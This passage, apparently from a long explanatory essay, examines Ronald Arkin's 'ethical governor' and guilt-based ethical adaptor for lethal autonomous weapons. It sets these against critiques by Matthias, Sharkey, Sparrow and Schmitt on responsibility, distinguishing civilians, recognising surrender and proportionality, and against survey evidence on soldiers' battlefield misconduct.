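Matthias also asked who could guarantee that a machine follows its encoded rules. Software engineers have since partly answered this question. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes earlier work in which two of its authors mathematically proved that the program controlling an autonomous vehicle never carries out a plan it "knows" to be unethical unless it has no ethical alternative. If it has none, it chooses the least unethical plan. This exception would not arise in Arkin's design, where doing nothing is always an acceptable alternative. In principle, an army could therefore prove to inspectors that its governor obeyed the rules, but it would have to show them the program. The proof would also cover only the information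 the program had, so it could not help a hospital that was missing from the map.

One of Matthias's weaker objections is that the idea of a governor treats morality as a feedback loop, which measures how far an action departs from the right one and corrects it. This describes Watt's device well, since it constantly measures the engine's speed and adjusts the valve. But the objection applies mostly to the name of Arkin's software, which works more like a gate. It checks a proposed attack before it happens and either blocks it or lets it through.

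In the interview, Matthias also argued that rules of engagement contradict each other and so cannot guide a machine. His example came from rules for the Kosovo conflict quoted in Arkin's book. One rule protected civilians and civilian objects, while another made enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, which Matthias read as including airliners. But the governor settles such conflicts by checking prohibitions first, and no obligation can override them. An airliner would be safe as long as the robot recognised it as one, so the main difficulty is again recognition.

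Matthias's argument about conscience was stronger. People sometimes refuse an order because they think it is wrong, even if the rules permit it. Matthias mentioned Germans who saved lives by refusing orders under the Nazis, and said that programmable robots would have carried out the same orders without hesitation. A governor can block an attack, but only for reasons that its owners have encoded, and it will enforce evil rules as reliably as good ones.

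Arkin could answer that he set out to make robots obey the laws of war, not to give them a conscience. This is probably the best defence of the concept, and it also answers Matthias's complaint that Arkin confused laws and rules of engagement with moral rules. But it fits poorly with how Arkin sometimes presented the work. The final report to the Army stated that the project had generated an artificial "conscience", though it put the word in quotation marks. "Legal governor" would have been a more accurate name. Such software could still help an army that wanted to obey the law and worried about mistakes, but it would do little to restrain an army with no such wish.

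Engineers have since used the idea where this conflict of interest is much smaller. Arkin and a colleague, Jaeeun Shim, adapted the governor to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check against explicit rules. The comparison with Watt's governor suits these machines better, because a factory owner normally wants the robot arm to stop before it hits someone.

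## How did the robot's design deal with responsibility and mistakes?

The governor was one of four components that Arkin proposed adding to a robot's control software. The responsibility advisor made an operator accept responsibility before a mission and warned her if she tried to override the rules. Ethical behavioural control would have applied the rules earlier than the governor, while the robot was still working out what to do. The ethical adaptor took weapons away from the robot after a mistake.

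### Signing for a mission

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, wanted to settle in advance who would answer for two kinds of failure. In one, an operator overrides the rules and the robot then does something wrong. In the other, nobody intends any harm, but somebody has encoded or applied a rule badly. Their 2009 prototype took the operator through five steps:

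1. She enters her name, military ID number and the date of her latest training. The program checks these against a military network (in the prototype, a separate server stood in for it).
2. She picks a mission from a library that her commander has already approved. She can read the mission's history or rehearse it in simulation.
3. The program shows her each of the mission's obligations to attack, in plain English. She clicks to confirm that she knows it, and then sees related news stories with a summary, the laws of war that apply and a relevance rating.
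4. The program shows her any prohibitions that have changed since her training, and she accepts each one in the same way.
5. She types her name to accept responsibility. The advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor, and the mission begins.

In the full design, the program would also have to explain how the army had established military necessity, how the robot would identify combatants, and how it would match its force to the threat. It would retrieve similar past missions along with expert ethicists' verdicts on them, and the operator would have to confirm that she had considered these. Whoever wrote the rules of engagement would be responsible for them, as would whoever translated them into code. Only military personnel could run the robot, because civilians have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

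The main example, "Taliban Muster in Cemetery", came from a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The advisor told the user that the mission obliged her to fire on enemy targets but forbade firing on those near cultural property. She would therefore know before take-off what the robot should do if it found fighters in a cemetery. A second example used footage of an Apache helicopter attacking three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The crew killed two and was then told to kill the third, who was wounded. For a drone on a similar mission, the advisor reminded the user of her duties towards prisoners.

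These examples showed that the program displayed the right rules, but not whether its advice changed anyone's decisions, because the only user was an experimenter pretending to be new to the system. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments to test whether operators who received the advice would follow the laws of war more closely. That question seems more important, since people often click through warnings without reading them.

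### Overriding the governor

The design also let an operator overrule the governor during a mission. The governor set a variable called Permission-To-Fire to true or false, and an override reversed that value.

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Robot can fire |
| Fire | Off | Robot can fire |
| Fire | On | Robot cannot fire |

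One operator can stop an attack immediately from her console. To permit an attack that the governor has forbidden, two people must each enter a code, ideally the operator and her immediate superior. The program lists every rule the attack would break, explains why, and shows the text of the law if the operator asks for it. She must tick off each rule separately. The program then logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and to unspecified "International Authorities". From that point, Arkin considers the robot an extension of the soldier and no longer autonomous, and the people who overrode the governor accept all responsibility for what the robot does.

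Arkin and colleagues took the case for such an override from Walzer, who thought a leader might have to break the laws of war to avert an imminent catastrophe. But they also believed that a robot should refuse unlawful orders, and suggested that it might be wiser to leave the override out, so that the system could err only by not firing. The reporting rule also has a weakness, because it requires an army to send outsiders immediate evidence of its own possible war crimes, and an army that expected to commit any could remove that part of the program.

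Under the rules in the table, an override meant to stop an attack could also end up permitting it. Suppose an operator switches the override on to stop an attack on a truck, and the truck then parks beside a mosque. The governor now forbids the attack too, but if the override is still on, it reverses that decision and the robot can fire. A finished system would presumably prevent this by requiring the two codes again, but a separate "stop" command that can never permit an attack would be safer.

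### Rules inside the behaviours

Ethical behavioural control would put the relevant rules inside each behaviour that can use lethal force. A behaviour for attacking vehicles, for example, would contain the prohibition on damaging hospitals. Near a hospital, it would generate an attack that spared the building, or no attack. The robot would waste less time generating attacks that the governor would block.

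The governor would still be necessary, because two acceptable suggestions can produce an unacceptable result when combined. One behaviour might aim a bomb at a tank while another steers the aircraft away from gunfire, and that turn might bring a hospital within range of the blast. In his final report to the Army, Arkin listed the governor, the advisor and the adaptor as working prototypes, but included ethical behavioural control only as a design recommendation.

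### Guilt as a number

Some attacks will do more harm than the robot predicted. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) proposed that the robot should then change its behaviour, much as guilt changes a person's. The adaptor stores guilt as a number, which rises when people criticise the robot's conduct or when the robot detects that an attack went worse than expected.

After each attack, the robot estimates the harm from its sensors, reports from troops on the ground and any other intelligence. For each type of harm, such as civilian casualties, it compares the actual amount, *d*, with the amount it predicted, *p*. Guilt increases if

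*d* − *p* > *t*

where *t* is a tolerance set in advance. If the tolerance for civilian casualties is zero, a single unpredicted death is enough.

To calculate the size of the increase, Arkin and colleagues adapted a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

Guilt = *a*(β − θ)

Here β (beta) measures how bad the outcome was, and θ (theta) is a guilt threshold that someone sets for the robot before the mission. The factor *a* depends on the mission's military necessity. It is 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same harm produces less guilt on a more important mission. To find β, the adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds the results, and includes an adjustment based on what the operator reports. The prototype used these weights:

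| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Each friendly casualty | Infinite |
| Each civilian casualty | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allows | 25 |

The last two weights apply to the size of the misjudgment, not to a count of people or buildings.

In the team's example, an unmanned helicopter carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit, predicting no civilian casualties and no serious damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover two dead civilians, and the robot sees that the blast has badly damaged a nearby building. The team treated both predictions as wrong by one step, from none to low. With medium military necessity, no friendly casualties, and the threshold and operator's adjustment apparently at zero, the calculation is:

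0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

The maximum guilt value was 100, and each class of weapon had its own threshold below that, with lower thresholds for more destructive weapons. The helicopter's value of 57.75 was above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disabled them and the helicopter continued with its other weapons. In a second attack it used Hellfire missiles and again killed more civilians than it had predicted. Guilt reached the maximum, and the adaptor disabled all its remaining weapons, though the helicopter could still do reconnaissance.

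The guilt value can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor, which requires her to accept responsibility and submit to a later review. Without an override, once guilt reaches the maximum, the weapons stay off until people have reviewed what happened. The design also let this review add prohibitions for later missions, but the team had not built that part.

### Is it really guilt?

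Arkin and colleagues use "guilt" as the name for a variable that changes how the robot behaves, and say in a footnote that the robot does not feel guilty in the way a person might. They chose guilt over shame because guilt concerns a particular act and tends to make people behave better, whereas shame concerns the whole person. They had no good model of compassion, but argued that a robot obeying the laws of war would act compassionately in practice, since those laws already protect civilians and the wounded. The public was divided on whether soldiers' emotions belonged in machines. Arkin reported that in the Army survey, 49% of respondents thought guilt would benefit a military robot and 59% thought sympathy would, while 75% opposed giving it anger.

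The adaptor is mostly a safety cut-off. A person who feels guilty usually thinks about what went wrong and tries to put it right. The closest equivalent in the design was the review, which had not been built. After the first attack, the helicopter has fewer weapons, but the system does not determine whether its sensors failed or the civilians were hidden indoors.

This can still be useful, because a robot that keeps underestimating the harm it does should not keep its largest bombs, whatever the reason for the errors. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot able to stop using its weapons after unexpected events is better than one that cannot. But the formula is odd if its purpose is to catch unreliable predictions. The same two deaths and damaged building would add 77 points on a mission of low necessity and only 38.5 on one of high necessity, even though the predictions were equally wrong.

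The formula is also odd as a model of guilt. On a medium-necessity mission, if the robot had predicted twenty civilian deaths and the target's importance allowed them, those deaths would add at most 15 points. A single friendly death would immediately disable every weapon. The team chose these weights arbitrarily and did not recommend them for real missions, so they are not evidence of what Arkin thought lives were worth. But an army would have to choose its own weights, and it might well choose similar ones. The adaptor also depends on someone finding the dead. In the example, ground forces found them, but if a robot killed civilians in a remote area, their deaths might never be recorded.

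Arkin hoped to use these ideas outside war. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he proposed adding compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse to robots that look after children or elderly people, to help preserve their dignity. He acknowledged the risk that people would become attached to such machines and lose touch with reality, which Sparrow had raised in a paper on robot dogs. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a three-year project on how a robot might reconcile the different answers that ethical theories give.

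The governor was fairly easy to adapt to health care, as Arkin did in his work with people who have Parkinson's disease. The adaptor would need more changes. It makes a drone less dangerous by disabling its weapons, but disabling a care robot's functions could leave a fallen patient with nobody to help her up.

### Does a signature close the responsibility gap?

Arkin and colleagues answered Sparrow directly. They thought the problem of responsibility could be solved if the system made clear at every stage who was responsible, although they admitted it would be naïve to expect the advisor to solve every difficulty. They also pointed out that weapons such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx already had some autonomy and were not generally considered unethical.

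The advisor does make it clear who is responsible in some cases. If two officers override the governor, they have read the rule and chosen to break it. If the robot attacks a convoy because its orders say "Enemy convoys must be engaged", the operator cannot claim she did not expect it to attack convoys. And because the governor permits an attack only when an obligation requires it, every attack it approves can be traced to an instruction that a named person accepted. That acceptance is a better basis for blame than the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens later proposed, since the operator knows the particular mission and its rules.

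But Sparrow's objection was that blaming someone for a choice she could not control is unfair, even if she has agreed to sign for it. A signature makes blame fairer only if she knew what might go wrong, and the screens that Arkin and colleagues describe don't include an estimate of how often the robot misidentifies people. An operator who reads that the robot may not attack soldiers who have surrendered could reasonably conclude that it won't. If it attacks them anyway, her signature shows that she relied on a rule that failed. She has also signed for a mission that her commander approved and software that other people wrote, so the person easiest to identify may be one of those with the least control.

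Telling the commander the error rate would help. On Himmelreich's view, she is responsible for the risk she takes, and the advisor could record that she knew how large it was. Arkin's more recent work for DARPA moves in this direction. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner and colleagues, proposes running many variations of a mission in simulation and scoring the weapon on five principles, one of which is responsibility. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. Letters can record conduct beyond what the law requires, such as extra care to spare civilians. These scores would give a commander better grounds for accepting responsibility, but Sparrow's objection would still apply if the robot did something that none of the simulations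 had included.

Matthias's objection concerned machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, and Arkin responded by restricting the learning. Arkin and colleagues did not want neural networks or similar methods in any of the ethical components. The adaptor could change the robot's rules, but only in a form that people could read and never during a mission, and the operator would see the changes before the next mission. Matthias had accepted that people can check and correct a machine's explicit rules. Arkin and colleagues argued that if people can inspect the robot's beliefs in this way, responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it.

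This restriction is probably Arkin's strongest reply to both philosophers, because it avoids building the kind of machine that worried them, but it covers only the ethical components. The robot also needs perception software to tell a man who is surrendering from a man who is about to shoot. Learning is most useful in that software, and its errors are hardest to predict there. If a neural network mistakes raised hands for a threat, the governor may approve the attack even though the operator accepted every rule and nobody overrode anything.

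## Can software apply the rules on civilians and proportionate harm?

Noel Sharkey thought the main flaw in the idea of a lawful killer robot was the assumption, built into Arkin's governor, that the robot could recognise civilians. In *Robots of death*, a 2008 talk, he warned that people were "sleepwalking" into a world where robots decide whom to kill. Over the next four years he explained why he expected robots to make these decisions badly.

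### What a sensor can detect

Some weapons could already distinguish one kind of target from another. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives at the radar if it isn't friendly. It can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, describes the American Skeet warhead, which searches for hot objects of a certain height and so would hit a bus as readily as a military truck. The Skeet stays within the law only because people choose where to drop it and it reaches only a few hundred feet, whereas a mobile robot could roam until its fuel ran out.

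Using cameras, lasers and infrared sensors, a robot could detect that something was human, but not much else. That might be enough against an army in clearly marked uniforms, but the robots were meant for wars against insurgents, who often look like civilians.

Better sensors alone would not enable software to identify civilians. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the computer then needs a precise definition of a civilian, which the treaties do not give. The hard cases also depend on context and intention. For example, a child may be carrying an empty rifle because somebody forced her to. In "Killing Made Easy", Sharkey discusses an example from The Economist's report on Arkin's work, in which a drone waits for a car full of terrorists to overtake a bus full of schoolchildren before destroying the car. He asks how the drone would determine that the bus was not full of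 guards.

In 2012, Sharkey thought that within fifty years machines might be capable of some limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances. He suspected that matching human judgment might be computationally intractable, though he conceded in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. General-purpose models can now suggest what people in a photograph are doing and why, which is a large part of what he meant by common sense. But this ability does not show how often a weapon would misjudge people at night, through smoke, or when they are trying to fool it.

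### What 95% accuracy would mean

Even an accurate classifier can mistake many civilians for fighters. Suppose a robot patrols a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 of them fighters, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. It would label 140 people as fighters, and 45 of them would be civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as fighters | 95 | 45 |
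| Not flagged | 5 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The robot flags 140 people as fighters, and 45 of them, about a third, are civilians. It wrongly flags only one civilian in 20, but the town has nine times as many civilians as fighters, so even that low rate produces many errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were fighters, about five in six of those it flagged would be civilians.

Arkin argued that a robot should not fire when it is unsure. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can follow a policy of "first-do-no-harm" and risk its own destruction while it finds out more. This is an advantage over a frightened soldier, and the governor's certainty threshold was a way to put the policy into practice. But a threshold helps only if the stated certainties are accurate. Of the people the software classifies as fighters with 95% certainty, about 95 in 100 must actually be fighters.

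This can easily go wrong. Suppose the army tested the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and 95% of the people it flagged were fighters. The engineers therefore programmed it to report a certainty of 0.95 whenever it flagged someone. In the town, only 68% of the people it flags are fighters, but it still reports 0.95, so all 140 meet a threshold of 0.95. If the engineers corrected for the town's population, the software would report 0.68 and the robot would not fire at anyone, which would protect the civilians but leave the army with little use for the robot.

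A second look might help. If the errors on the two looks were independent, the robot would flag about 90 fighters both times, but only two civilians. In practice many errors would repeat, because a farmer who carries a rifle to guard against thieves looks just as much like a fighter the second time.

### Places without civilians

Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, gave the main legal reply to the critics in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He accuses Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert.

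By the same reasoning, a robot that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier is lawful in itself if it can be used somewhere with no civilians. Schmitt's examples are an attack on a tank formation in remote desert and fighting on the high seas far from shipping routes. The army would need to be able to keep the robot there, for instance by limiting its range or operating time. A robot meant to attack people in cities would be unlawful unless it could distinguish fighters from civilians.

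This is a good answer to the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever obey the law, but it does little to answer Sharkey's doubts about towns and insurgencies. Sharkey had also conceded in 2009 that a robot confined to a "kill box" could have the same legal status as a bombing mission. He still wanted new laws to constrain such weapons, partly because he thought a government that wanted to use them could always construct a legal argument for doing so.

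Arkin also wanted to limit where robots fought. Arkin (2015) recommends using them alongside soldiers in intense wars between states, not against insurgents, for specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the Korean demilitarized zone. The demilitarized zone is a fairly suitable place for them because few civilians should be there. Clearing rooms is less suitable because families shelter in buildings and cornered soldiers surrender in them. In his 2013 essay, Arkin listed recognising people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges" still to be solved.

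A person of uncertain status counts as a civilian, but Schmitt explains that doubt forbids an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. How much doubt that takes depends on the circumstances, so soldiers may act on less certainty in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. He thinks software could estimate the probability that someone is a lawful target, lowering it for a child and raising it for a person who is firing a weapon. He expects it to be harder to decide how high that probability must be to allow an attack, and would leave that decision to human operators. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue against treating the required certainty as a particular threshold, because armies do not choose targets that way. If they are right, a robot that applied one threshold throughout a mission would be following a simplified version of the law.

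### Could a robot recognise surrender?

Even on a battlefield without civilians, there are people a robot may not attack, such as soldiers who surrender. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, accepts that existing systems can tell a tank from a truck, and suggests that a robot might even find soldiers by looking for body-sized heat sources within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a soldier who surrenders may still be standing next to a rifle, so the robot also has to recognise what he is doing.

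Forces signal surrender in different ways. Infantry drop their weapons, leave cover and raise their hands. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow thinks robots might learn to recognize the signals that tanks and ships use, but that recognizing surrender by infantry and irregular fighters in a city or jungle would be much harder.

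Some soldiers also pretend to surrender, which is a war crime. If a robot spared everyone who raised their hands, enemy soldiers could do so whenever it appeared and start shooting again once it left. If it sometimes fired anyway, it might kill people who had honestly given up. The robot probably could not take prisoners, so soldiers who surrendered to it in good faith might be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time if nobody came to collect them. The side that sent the robot might then start to see every surrender to a robot as a trick.

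How reliable the robot would have to be depends partly on moral theory. Sparrow considers three standards for recognising surrender: how well soldiers actually do it, how well they would do it if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He does not choose between them. He says that people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should accept the lowest, since a robot that met it would already reduce the evils of war, and that people who think surrendered soldiers have a right not to be attacked should demand at least the second.

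Sparrow also looks for ways to avoid the problem. A human could approve every attack, but then the robot could not fight without a radio link. The robot could attack only people who are actively firing, but enemies would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. Every unit could carry an electronic "surrender beacon", but insurgents probably would not have them, and a soldier who lost his would have no way to surrender to a robot. Sparrow thinks the most promising solution is to use robots only in kinds of warfare where surrender is easy to recognise or, as in air-to-air combat, has no agreed signal. Schmitt and Arkin recommended something similar, although Sparrow stresses how much it would restrict the weapons.

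The need to recognise surrender also depends on the time between launch and impact. A weapon on what Sparrow calls a "tight leash" strikes so soon after launch that its target has little chance to surrender. Recognising surrender is a much more serious problem for a drone that loiters for hours before it chooses a target.

### How many deaths are too many?

Sharkey points out that the law provides no unit for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage. It does not specify, for example, how many children's lives equal the death of one insurgent. Commanders still have to make such decisions, and he thinks they make them subjectively.

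In his 2012 article, Sharkey distinguishes an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to do the least harm, and US forces already had software to help with this. If a target is near a school with 200 children, the software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. By this distinction, the governor's search for a release point dealt with the easy problem, while whoever filled in its harm table had to solve the hard one.

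The American procedure for estimating collateral damage similarly separates estimating harm from weighing it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) replaced a 2007 manual, so the method already existed when Sharkey was making these objections. As Schmitt describes it, planners consider a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside, and then estimate how many will probably die. The higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must approve the attack. Schmitt sees no reason why a machine would make this estimate less reliably than a person. But the estimate does not determine whether the attack is lawful, because the commander still has to weigh it against the military advantage.

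That advantage changes during a war. An attack that destroys a command post and kills five civilians achieves more early on than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt doubted in 2013 that machines would soon be able to assess this well. He suggested that people set in advance a cautious limit on the civilian harm allowed for each type of target, such as a tank. The software could then raise the limit if it found many tanks together, and adjust it depending on whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it.

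Schmitt and Sharkey therefore agree that a human has to decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a tank. They disagree about whether the human can make that decision beforehand. Schmitt thinks this can be good enough, because the law requires attackers to be reasonable, not perfect, and judges them by the harm they expected. If they reasonably expected five deaths and the attack killed fifteen, it was lawful as long as five would not have been excessive. Sharkey wants a commander who knows the situation to make each decision. A limit set in advance seems most defensible for a short attack on a known target. On a long patrol, the reasons for the limit may no longer hold by the time the robot finds a tank.

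### The trouble with "ethical"

Sharkey also thought the vocabulary made these problems look closer to a solution than they were. He borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had complained that researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the code would do, such as "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested renaming such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still thought the code could understand.

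Sharkey thought "ethical governor" and "guilt" were loaded terms. Arkin's guilt variable disables weapons much as a thermostat switches off the heating, and Sharkey thought "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. He imagined a care home owner who let elderly residents freeze to save money until the law forced him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, although the people who required it made a moral decision.

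A weapons disabler that saved civilians would be worth having under any name, but Sharkey had some evidence that readers misunderstood what the governor did. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars who opposed a ban, had cited Arkin's work as one of the most ambitious efforts to capture distinction and proportionality in algorithms. Sharkey replied that Arkin was not doing research on either, because the governor relied on other systems, not yet developed, to identify combatants. This is fair about distinction but a little harsh about proportionality, since the prototype did at least address the easy problem.

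### What better recognition would change

The best-known American effort to use AI in targeting is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which helps people find targets and is not an autonomous weapon. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence for its advocates' claims that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The investigation, which the monitoring group Airwars also published as *Maven's dawn*, covers early uses in Somalia. The software may not have caused the rise in deaths, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed, and early systems are weak evidence of what the best current ones could do. Still, the rise is a reason not to assume that better software will lead to fewer deaths. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people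 can check it (Oliverio, 2026). If so, human approval would catch fewer mistakes.

Better recognition would still answer several of Sharkey's objections. A good enough system could tell an ice cream from a gun, notice that the radar was on a school, and recognise most raised hands. It might not need a written definition of a civilian either, because software can learn from examples that people have labelled. But those people would have to decide disputed cases. If a farmer carries ammunition for a militia on some nights, lawyers may disagree about whether he is a lawful target while he ploughs his field the next morning. Their labels would build one answer into the software, in a form much harder to inspect than Arkin's written rules.

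A camera may not reveal whether a child's rifle is loaded or whether a soldier with raised hands means to surrender. Human soldiers often can't tell either, so armies would have to decide how much doubt to accept before a robot fires. Even if a robot identified everyone correctly, someone would still have to decide how many civilians it may kill to destroy a tank.

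## Could robots fight more ethically than soldiers?

In "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems", Arkin wrote that he did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle, but was convinced that "they can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing". By this standard, a robot that sometimes kills civilians by mistake could still be an improvement if soldiers in the same position would kill more of them.

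Taken literally, the sentence compares robots with the best that soldiers *can* do, but most of Arkin's evidence concerns what soldiers actually do. That evidence bears instead on the claim that future robots might obey the laws of war more often than today's soldiers do in similar situations. In the essay's abstract, Arkin is more cautious and says only that robots will "potentially" be capable of behaving better.

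### Why a robot might do better

The first of Arkin's six reasons was that a robot does not need to defend itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. Fleischman (2015) opposes such robots in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* but describes a good example of this advantage. During the Kosovo campaign in 1999, NATO ordered its pilots to stay above 15,000 feet for their own safety, and from that height they bombed a convoy of refugees' buses that they mistook for Serbian tanks. A robot aircraft could have flown lower to identify the vehicles.

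Robots would also feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. They could use sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person could. They could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. A robot working alongside soldiers could report any crimes it saw, and its presence might make the soldiers behave better.

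Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment was the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Fleischman points out that software also contributed. The crew trusted the system that coordinated the patrol's radars, which had given the airliner a label recently used for a fighter jet coming in to land. This made it easier for them to believe, mistakenly, that the airliner was diving to attack.

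Several of the six advantages do not require autonomy. The operator of a remotely controlled aircraft is also out of danger, and an unarmed camera can record a war crime. Arkin replied that people misuse remotely controlled drones too, and that distance can make killing feel unreal. Speed and the absence of emotion are the advantages that depend most on autonomy.

### The survey of troops in Iraq

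Arkin's evidence about soldiers came mainly from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), which was primarily a study of mental health. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took part between 28 August and 3 October 2006. The survey was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, and it did so at the request of the American commander in Iraq.

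The questionnaires were anonymous. Mental Health Advisory Team V, which repeated the survey in 2007, describes four groups of ethical questions, on attitudes to insurgents and noncombatants, the respondent's conduct, willingness to report comrades, and training. The questions about conduct covered how often respondents had insulted noncombatants, unnecessarily damaged property, or unnecessarily hit or kicked someone, and whether their units had "modified" or ignored the rules of engagement.

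About 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. The table gives some of the other results.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
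| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. Heavy combat, mental health problems and the loss of a team member were also associated with more misconduct.

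The link between anger and misconduct is probably the most useful finding for Arkin, because it fits his claim that emotion leads to crimes. But it is only a correlation, and soldiers who see the worst fighting may both be angrier and have more opportunities for misconduct.

The percentages are less reliable. Local medical staff and commanders chose who took part, mostly from front-line units, and nobody had validated the ethical questions, so the 2007 team did not treat the answers as estimates for the whole army. The choice of units does little to weaken Arkin's case, because armed robots would replace front-line troops. Published figures from the 2006 survey also disagree. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) states that 13% of the soldiers reported damaging property, which is hard to reconcile with a total of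 about 10% for all mistreatment. Some troops may also have hidden misconduct, even on an anonymous form.

More seriously, none of the five questions about conduct asked about unlawful killing. Arkin's governor checked only lethal actions, so it was not designed to prevent most of what the troops admitted doing. Their attitudes are alarming, but the 2007 team noted that attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that the troops were not acting on their views about torture.

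Arkin also cited a more relevant 1975 study of Vietnam. It found that all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or helped in the murder of noncombatants. These figures combine killers with witnesses, so they cannot show how many soldiers were murderers.

The surveys show that soldiers often fall short of their armies' standards, but they don't cover robots. Robots would probably fail in different ways. A soldier who kicks a farmer usually knows that he is a farmer, whereas a robot might shoot a farmer because it mistook his shovel for a rifle, and removing anger does not make that mistake less likely.

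### Soldiers also prevent crimes

Pity and disgust can stop a soldier from committing a crime, and a robot would lack these emotions too. Human Rights Watch made this objection in 2012. In Warner and colleagues' first sample, of 397 soldiers, 34 said they had seen a member of their unit mistreat a noncombatant, and 20 said they had stopped one from doing so. To show how hard it is to train people to fight, Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. Historians dispute these figures, but if they are roughly right, they may also show how reluctant people are to kill.

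Arkin's answer was to give the robot a right to refuse unethical orders, which he listed first among the research aims in his 2014 slides. A robot might refuse more reliably than a frightened young soldier under pressure from his sergeant. But Matthias's objection about conscience applies here too, since the robot could refuse only what its encoded rules forbade.

Governments order many atrocities. In a 2010 essay, Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including ethnic cleansing, punishment and strategic usefulness, and argues that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. The leaders who would command the robots can still think this way. Robots might therefore reduce the crimes that soldiers commit against orders, but make it easier for a government to carry out the crimes it orders. The first effect could well be larger in a law-abiding army, but a dictator's army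 would have fewer people who might refuse criminal orders.

### Better training instead of robots

The survey that Arkin used to argue for robots also led the Army to try ethics training, which was much cheaper. When the 2007 survey found about as much misconduct as the 2006 one, an American general in Iraq ordered the training for all the troops under his command. In a course lasting 60 to 90 minutes, officers showed their subordinates short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and led discussions about what the soldiers in them should have done.

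Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 from the same brigade surveyed about three months after it.

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessarily damaged or destroyed property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
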